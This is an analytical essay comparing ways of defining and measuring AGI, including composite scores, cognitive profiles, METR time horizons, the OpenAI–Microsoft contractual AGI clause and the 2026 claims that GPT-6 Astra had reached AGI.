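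- *n* is the number of domains, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the scores in them, from 0 to 100.
- *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. At *p* = 0, where one can't divide by *p*, Fourati uses the geometric mean.
- Fourati first replaces any score of zero with a tiny floor, ε (epsilon), so that the calculation doesn't break down.

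There is no obviously correct value of *p*, so Fourati averages over all values from −1 to 1. On a graph of the score against *p*, this corresponds to the area under the curve (AUC), divided by the width of the range:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean, with the floor | 0 | 16 |
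| Harmonic mean, with the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence measure (AUC) | 7 | 24 |

These are Fourati's figures, and the arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total of 57 that Hendrycks and colleagues give. The geometric mean of 16 would be zero without the floor, ε, which Fourati set at one millionth. That floor gives 16 if the scores are written as fractions of 1, but about 10 if they run from 0 to 100, as in the formula. A floor of 1% would give 39. Fourati describes ε as a minimal detectable competence, but a battery scored in whole points can't detect anything close to a millionth. The coherence measure depends less on the floor as long as the floor is tiny (without one it would be about 22 instead of 24), but a floor of 1% would raise it to about 36.

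Fourati also argues that the coherence measure agrees better than the arithmetic mean with other difficult tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its coherence score of 24 than to its mean of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a different set of reasoning problems, close to its coherence score of 7. This is weak support because it rests on two models and two unrelated tests, and a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose sharply within a year.

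The best argument for the measure is that some abilities are bottlenecks. An assistant that forgets every conversation can't take over a project that lasts for months, however good its mathematics is. But a geometric mean treats every domain as a bottleneck, which is wrong even for people. A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of zero, yet deaf people clearly have general intelligence.

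Dividing the list more finely makes this worse. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's domain scores as weighted geometric means of their parts. Auditory processing dropped from 60 to about 1, because GPT-5 scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and the sounds within words, despite full marks for recognising speech. On-the-spot reasoning dropped from 70 to 19. Fourati concludes that even the 24 is optimistic, but the result seems to show instead that anyone can push a strict average towards zero by splitting an ability into enough parts.

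The geometric mean would also make an awkward threshold for a rule. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54. A developer could therefore cross a legal threshold by adding one mediocre memory feature, and might withhold the feature to stay below it.

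### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's scheme of March 2026, by Burnell and colleagues, does not combine results across domains, so it avoids the problem of averaging them. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

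Six of the ten overlap loosely with the earlier list. Speed is not among the ten because it depends partly on hardware and the network connection, but Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Learning is listed separately from memory, so a system could do well at keeping track of what it knows and badly at acquiring anything new.

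Besides private, audited tests, the scheme needs a large sample of people for comparison. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want to cover a wide range of people, but they set this minimum because many real-world tasks need abilities developed through schooling.

The system's result in each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. If it beats 620 of 1,000 people at the memory tasks, it is at the 62nd percentile for memory. Ten such percentiles make up its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues describe three examples, all of them hypothetical:

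- A system below the human median in one or more faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real situations.
- A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many of them.
- A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything tested. Even then Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

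They don't say which of these profiles is AGI, but they do say that a system lagging behind people in any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This rules out the first profile, but whether the second qualifies remains open.

The second profile is also harder to achieve than "above average" suggests, because very few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be higher, but still well under half. A system with this profile would therefore be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

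Burnell and colleagues published no profile of a real model. When their framework came out, five of the ten faculties such a profile would cover lacked adequate tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Their announcement launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five, with results due on 1 June 2026.

### The same system under different schemes

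The schemes differ most in whom they compare the machine with and what they do about a single failure.

| Scheme | People used for comparison | Mark to reach | Effect of failing one ability completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the skill, chosen task by task | Median or better on most tasks, for Competent AGI | Possibly none |
| AGI score | A well-educated adult, described but not sampled | 100% | Loss of 10 points |
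| Coherence measure | The same well-educated adult | 100% | Loss of most of the score |
| Cognitive profile | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | None stated | Evidence that the system lacks human generality |

A model could have full marks in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains but zero in long-term memory storage because it keeps nothing from one session to the next. It might well be a Competent AGI under the 2023 levels, unless the unwritten list of tasks required learning. Its AGI score would be 90%, but it would score about 36 on the coherence measure if the zero were left unchanged. In a cognitive profile, nearly everyone in the sample would outperform it at remembering things over time, so it would fail to match human generality.

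A model with the abilities of a good school-leaver could get the opposite result. Suppose it scores slightly above the median of Burnell and colleagues' sample in all ten faculties, so it has no weakness relative to that sample. The 2023 levels would compare its legal work with that of people trained in law, and its chemistry with that of people who know chemistry. It would do worse than both groups, and if the list included enough such tasks, it would be only an Emerging AGI. It would probably lose points on the AGI score too, since many adults who finished school can't do calculus.

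Neither of these imaginary models is especially strange. The forgetful expert is GPT-5 with its other gaps filled.

### Whether tests made for people work on machines

All of these comparisons assume that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not. The theory behind the AGI score is based on patterns in human performance, and a test result indicates an ability only if those patterns hold. They did not hold for GPT-4, which earned full marks for writing but none for handling letters, a category that includes questions as easy as naming the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who writes clear essays can almost always answer such questions. GPT-4 processed text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the way it received text affected its score on a reading test designed for people.

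Vision provides a similar case. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test that psychologists use to measure reasoning, test-takers choose the shape that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures, enough to beat most people. The picture version largely tested those models' vision, so someone who treated the lower score as a measure of reasoning would have concluded that the models couldn't reason.

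Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats and reporting the uncertainty. That should catch a problem like the one with Raven's matrices. It can't establish what a human-style faculty means for a machine, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their list. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how weaknesses in particular faculties affect performance on practical tasks, so they want anyone who deploys a system to test it on the actual work as well.

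Tool use makes memory especially hard to assess. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model makes up for missing long-term memory by rereading huge amounts of text, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. They argue that such workarounds hide the underlying weakness, and that rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working once a task involves days or weeks of context. Yet their own tests measure only results, such as whether a model can remind a user of a shopping list. A chatbot that saves notes between sessions could pass without learning in the sense they mean. Burnell and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that web search would turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching, but they conclude only that tool use should be decided separately for each test and that human participants should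 have the same tools. Two honest testers could therefore give the same chatbot very different marks for memory.

Contamination, where a model has seen the test or something close to it during training, affects every scheme that publishes its questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or replacing them with similar ones. They also define the tasks in general terms, without tying the score to a fixed set of questions, so memorising their examples isn't enough. Different testers can therefore use different questions and arrive at different scores, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept. Private tests make results easier to compare, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions and the auditor who checks them. For a standard with legal consequences, private tests seem the better choice, because a company with money at stake will practise on any published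 questions.

Language and culture would cause more trouble in an international standard than in a research paper. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and aren't culturally neutral. Three of the ten points for reading and writing are for English usage, and the general knowledge questions include one on who is president of the United States. A model that worked well in Mandarin but poorly in English would lose marks for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Burnell and colleagues handle this better by requiring mastery of at least one language, which need not be English. But they don't specify which population their sample should represent. Adults who finished secondary school in Finland and in Brazil may have different medians, so an international committee would have to decide which population to use.

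## Defining AGI by the work it can do, and the contract that depended on it

Defining AGI by the work it can do avoids the need for a list of mental abilities on which to compare machines with people, because an employer can judge a finished job without knowing how the worker thinks. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018, takes this approach and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

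The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have to forecast whether a rival's future system would meet this definition, which is harder than judging a system that already exists. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology came to depend on a definition with almost the same wording.

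### "Most", "outperform" and "economically valuable"

"Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages, and the choice can determine whether a system counts as AGI. In a hypothetical country with 100 workers, 40 work in offices and earn $90,000 a year, and 60 are carers, builders and cooks who earn $30,000. An AI system that outperforms people at all the office work and nothing else covers 40% of the jobs but 67% of the wages ($3.6 million out of $5.4 million). It is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so it is harder for a system without a robot body to qualify than under the levels of Morris and colleagues, which cover only cognitive tasks.

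"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or at what price. A translation program might make slightly more mistakes than a professional but cost a thousandth as much, and many customers would prefer it. Whether it outperforms the translator depends on whether one compares quality alone or value for money. Translators can also use the program themselves, and a translator using it may outperform the program alone, even if the program outperforms an unaided translator.

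"Economically valuable" seems to exclude unpaid work, so looking after a toddler counts at a nursery but perhaps not at home. A bigger problem is that the economic value of work changes once machines can do it. Suppose AI takes over all the office work in the imaginary country and competition cuts the price of that work by 90%, from $3.6 million to $360,000. Office work then makes up only 17% of the total value. The system is as capable as before, but it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Fixing a base year for valuing work, such as 2018, could solve this, but the Charter doesn't specify one.

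### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, had proposed a similar idea in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass his employment test, machines must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The imaginary country would be at 40%, and a fall in the price of office work would not change that.

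"Acceptably" is a lower standard than "outperform", and a more practical one, since employers already judge whether people's work is acceptable. But counting whole jobs can hide progress on individual tasks. A system that can do nine-tenths of a nurse's tasks can't replace the nurse, so the fraction of jobs AI can do could stay near zero for years and then jump.

Thousands of special-purpose machines could also pass the test together, although none of them would be general. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn any of these jobs, much as people do. A collection of special-purpose machines could also qualify under the Charter, because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

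### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works with single tasks instead of whole jobs and measures their difficulty by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

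1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as possible. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs the AI agent six times on each task. An automatic check scores the runs, and reviewers look for any in which the agent cheated.
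3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

One can write the curve as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon.
- β (beta) controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

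If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of the headline figure.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their success also varies between tasks of the same length, so an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

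### The results of November 2026

The best models became too capable for METR's original tasks to measure well, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then tested public models on new, harder tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that they had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Horizons grow about tenfold a year at the new rate, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

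The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference in speed between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so the true figure for a reported horizon of 20 hours could be anywhere from about nine to 46. According to Faisal, the human times for the new tasks are also mostly estimates.

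Equal doublings don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set a threshold at a certain horizon couldn't assume that a system at half that horizon would need as much progress to reach it as earlier doublings had taken.

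### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system's horizon on software tasks is therefore not enough to show that it outperforms people at most work.

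The tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs. Each comes with instructions complete enough for a newcomer to attempt it, and a program can check the result. Experienced employees rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and they have to deal with other people. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

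METR tried to cover some of this in November by adding tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks that require judgment, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

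Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are far shorter on real work. At 80% reliability, Naam's figures are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times higher. Those estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores rather than measured directly by METR, which may explain part of the gap. Staff may also give models some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on the work its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. If that is true at a company whose staff write software and know the models well, it is hard to argue that the same models already outperform people at most work elsewhere.

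Even if time horizons could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to choose how long a horizon counts as AGI. People don't have a 50% horizon of 40 hours or any other particular length, so the scale has no natural human level.

### The AGI clause, from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft tied money to AGI without settling any of this. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' public statements. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing in it and that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract only became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, the trial over OpenAI's future. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically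 valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system", so a collection of narrow machines wouldn't qualify, but the other ambiguities remain.

TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* explains that at first OpenAI alone could declare that it had built AGI. Microsoft could then lose access to future models, so OpenAI stood to gain from a decision it controlled.

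The best-known version of the definition comes from a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. The report cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the requirement to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

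Profit can be measured, but it has little to do with general ability. A drug-discovery program might earn $100 billion, and a fully general system might earn nothing because rivals gave theirs away. The $100 billion was what OpenAI owed its investors, so if it had raised money on different terms, the profit required for "AGI" would have been different. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which seems to allow a declaration before the money came in. The parties would then have had to agree on a forecast.

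OpenAI and Microsoft published new terms on 28 October 2025, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service would also last only until AGI. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, so it no longer risked losing all its rights when AGI was declared.

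The companies didn't publish who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI declined to give details of how the members would be chosen. In a joint podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, showed that they had no shared definition of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The published terms set up a procedure but no criteria, so they don't support TechRadar's conclusion that the deal had turned AGI into a formal technical milestone. They also provided for a panel only after OpenAI had made a declaration, and mentioned no way for Microsoft to ask for a ruling.

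In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't include the definition, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether the profit test was part of it.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement never mentions AGI, but Willison inferred that the AGI clause had ended, as did Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. The inference is strong for the payments and the cloud exclusivity, which no longer depend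 on AGI, but weaker for the research rights, which OpenAI didn't mention. By the time Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke about AGI in September 2026, a declaration of AGI could no longer have stopped the payments.

### The clause as a legal definition

A definition in a rule needs an ability, a level, a test, a judge and a consequence. The table compares the three known versions of the clause on these five parts.

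| Part | 2019 contract (court exhibit) | Profit test (press reports) | October 2025 terms (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Economically valuable work | The same, plus making profits | Not stated |
| Level | Better than humans at most of it | The same, plus about $100 billion | Not stated |
| Test | None reported | None reported beyond the profit figure | Not stated |
| Judge | OpenAI alone, according to TechRadar | OpenAI alone, according to TechRadar | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
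| Consequence | Microsoft could lose access to future technology | Microsoft could lose access to future technology | Payments, cloud exclusivity and research rights end |

The companies worked hardest on what would follow from reaching AGI, and by October 2025 they had specified which rights would end, which would survive and for how long. They improved the process for judging whether AGI had been reached by adding outsiders, but gave no sign of having a test. Without one, the panel would have had to decide for itself what "most" and "outperform" meant, while two of the world's richest companies wanted opposite answers. Whichever way it ruled, the losing side would have had good grounds to sue.

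The same agreement also includes a measurable condition. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies didn't publish the limits, but engineers can count a model's training operations without agreeing on what intelligence is.

In April the companies resolved the remaining uncertainty about payments by setting a date and a cap, with OpenAI citing flexibility and certainty. This is a sensible way to settle a commercial dispute in advance, because applying a deadline at the end of 2030 doesn't require an expert panel. A safety rule can't rely on a fixed date, because it has to apply when a system becomes dangerous, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

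## Claims that AGI has arrived, and objections to the concept

With payments no longer at stake, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to declaring AGI on 3 September 2026, the day the company released GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither said which definition he was using, so others had to work out which definitions Astra might meet. Some researchers had already concluded that the concept itself was the problem.

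### What Brockman said

At a press briefing on Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age reports that he also predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes his strongest statement of the claim, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios attributed to the company in its headline, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

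OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his personal opinion that AGI had arrived, but the company took no position. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing from The New Stack, a technology news site. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports his opinion correctly, but also quotes him leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualified. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI's official account announced the model with benchmark results and didn't use the term.

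The opinion was also vague about which model had reached AGI. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, that he expected one of three models to cross "most people's AGI threshold": the previous model, Astra or the next one. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected a single big moment, but now thought AGI had arrived gradually. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

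OpenAI also uses a looser definition than the one in its Charter: AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in comments to Information Age which humans this meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and what tools and memory they could use.

### What Huang said

Huang was replying on X to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller heads Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus there. Huang agreed that AGI had arrived, noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and added that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web points out that Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These commercial ties do not make Huang wrong, but his post contained no evidence about what Astra could do.

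Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier declarations by Huang. In one, on a podcast in March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. The September post didn't mention this test, and an analyst told Roytburg that Astra's ability to pass it remained hypothetical. According to AInauten, Huang announced on an Nvidia earnings call that the company had "achieved AGI" and then dismissed the milestone as "senseless".

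Gary Marcus answered the September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, proposed checking the claim against interest rates. If investors expected AI to add several percentage points to economic growth, he told Roytburg, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly as many points. Astra's release barely moved real rates. This is some evidence against an imminent economic transformation, though investors can be wrong. It is little help in judging whether AGI has arrived under a definition based on mental abilities, because businesses might take years to make use of a system with those abilities.

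### The AGI Society's assessment

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It began by stating that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The older proposals it lists are:

- the Imitation Game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation;
- the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it;
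- psychometric testing, which uses intelligence tests made for people;
- the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where it must solve problems with whatever the room contains;
- the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which it must make coffee in an unfamiliar home;
- the Robot Student Test, in which it must take university courses alongside people and pass them;
- Nilsson's employment test.

The Society's evidence on the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test came only from earlier GPT models. The direct evidence on Astra came from modern benchmarks. ARC Prize had tested it independently on ARC-AGI-3, with the two very different scores described earlier. OpenAI's own reported results included 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

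These results cover reasoning, browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of them involves a robot, so they don't show whether Astra would pass the Coffee Test if connected to one. They don't settle Nilsson's test either, because an employer needs the whole job done and a benchmark samples only some of its tasks. The Society's comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than Huang's. Astra does very well on several tests researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence, but nobody has tried it on others.

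The Society also considered OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the AGI claims. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer can check. The Society therefore did not treat the discovery as evidence about Astra, because abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. Otherwise a company could claim AGI by combining one model's ability in mathematics, another's in driving and a third's in conversation.

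The same result does count towards a different claim, that OpenAI had reached AGI, which is how Axios reports Brockman's belief. The company could have done that with an unreleased model, but outsiders would find the claim much harder to check because they can't test that model.

### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months before the bet. Marcus and Brundage published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024, and agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

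| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
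| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but they can't divide the tasks among ten separate systems. The guideline for reasonable spending and effort is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel that both sides accept will judge the results. If AI systems manage eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

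Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are relevant to the task of learning video games, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task in the table. But one proof isn't enough for that task, because a clarification to the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 mathematical papers from different areas.

A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six points. To pass, it would also have to complete two of the four tasks at the limit of human ability, so hardly any person could pass. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition of Hendrycks and colleagues concrete, but the list is ten months older than that definition and far more demanding. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, for example. Forrester, a market research company, rightly objects that several of the tasks look more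 like superintelligence. Although passing would be impressive evidence of general ability, a system could fail and still have the abilities of an ordinary person.

Forrester's own verdict, that AGI is here but "barely competent", has the opposite weakness. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But software at its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, so it needs little generality. Even by this standard, Forrester found Astra just over the threshold on two of the three criteria and called collaboration "the thin leg".

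### The case that current systems already qualify

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a stronger case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They start from the assumption that people have general intelligence. Because it comes in degrees and varies from person to person, they argue, no fair standard can require a machine to do everything or to do it perfectly. They conclude that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" when the comparisons are fair and not biased towards humans.

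As evidence, Chen and colleagues cite a Turing test in March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. Language models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians to prove theorems, solved problems from PhD exams, and produced scientific hypotheses that experiments later supported. Chen and colleagues argue that critics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next step have "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" rather than a scientific theory.

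This reasoning counts against some of the objections to Astra. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but many brilliant adults can't ride a bicycle or sing in tune, and people don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. The argument even applies to GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage, since a brain injury that stops someone from forming new memories doesn't remove their ability to reason, talk or solve unfamiliar problems.

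Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that such generality could arise from mastering language. Developers train a language model on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but doing this well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. He therefore considers language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it can still do mathematics or play chess. He told Musser that language models have no such clean separation, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

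Other pioneers of the field disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple questions. His standard, much like Chollet's, requires efficient learning, and current models clearly don't meet it. When Goertzel used Astra, he found that it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself.

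Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply directly to the *Nature* article. They make three main points:

1. AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and people who infer it from benchmark scores have weakened the term.
2. Developers can train models for benchmarks, so high scores may not carry over to real work.
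3. Similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, without reasoning as people do.

The second point is the strongest, and the suspicion that developers had trained models on ARC-style puzzles supports it. The historical argument is less convincing, because Gubrud's 1997 definition and Legg and Hutter's formula both depend only on what a system achieves, not on its internal process.

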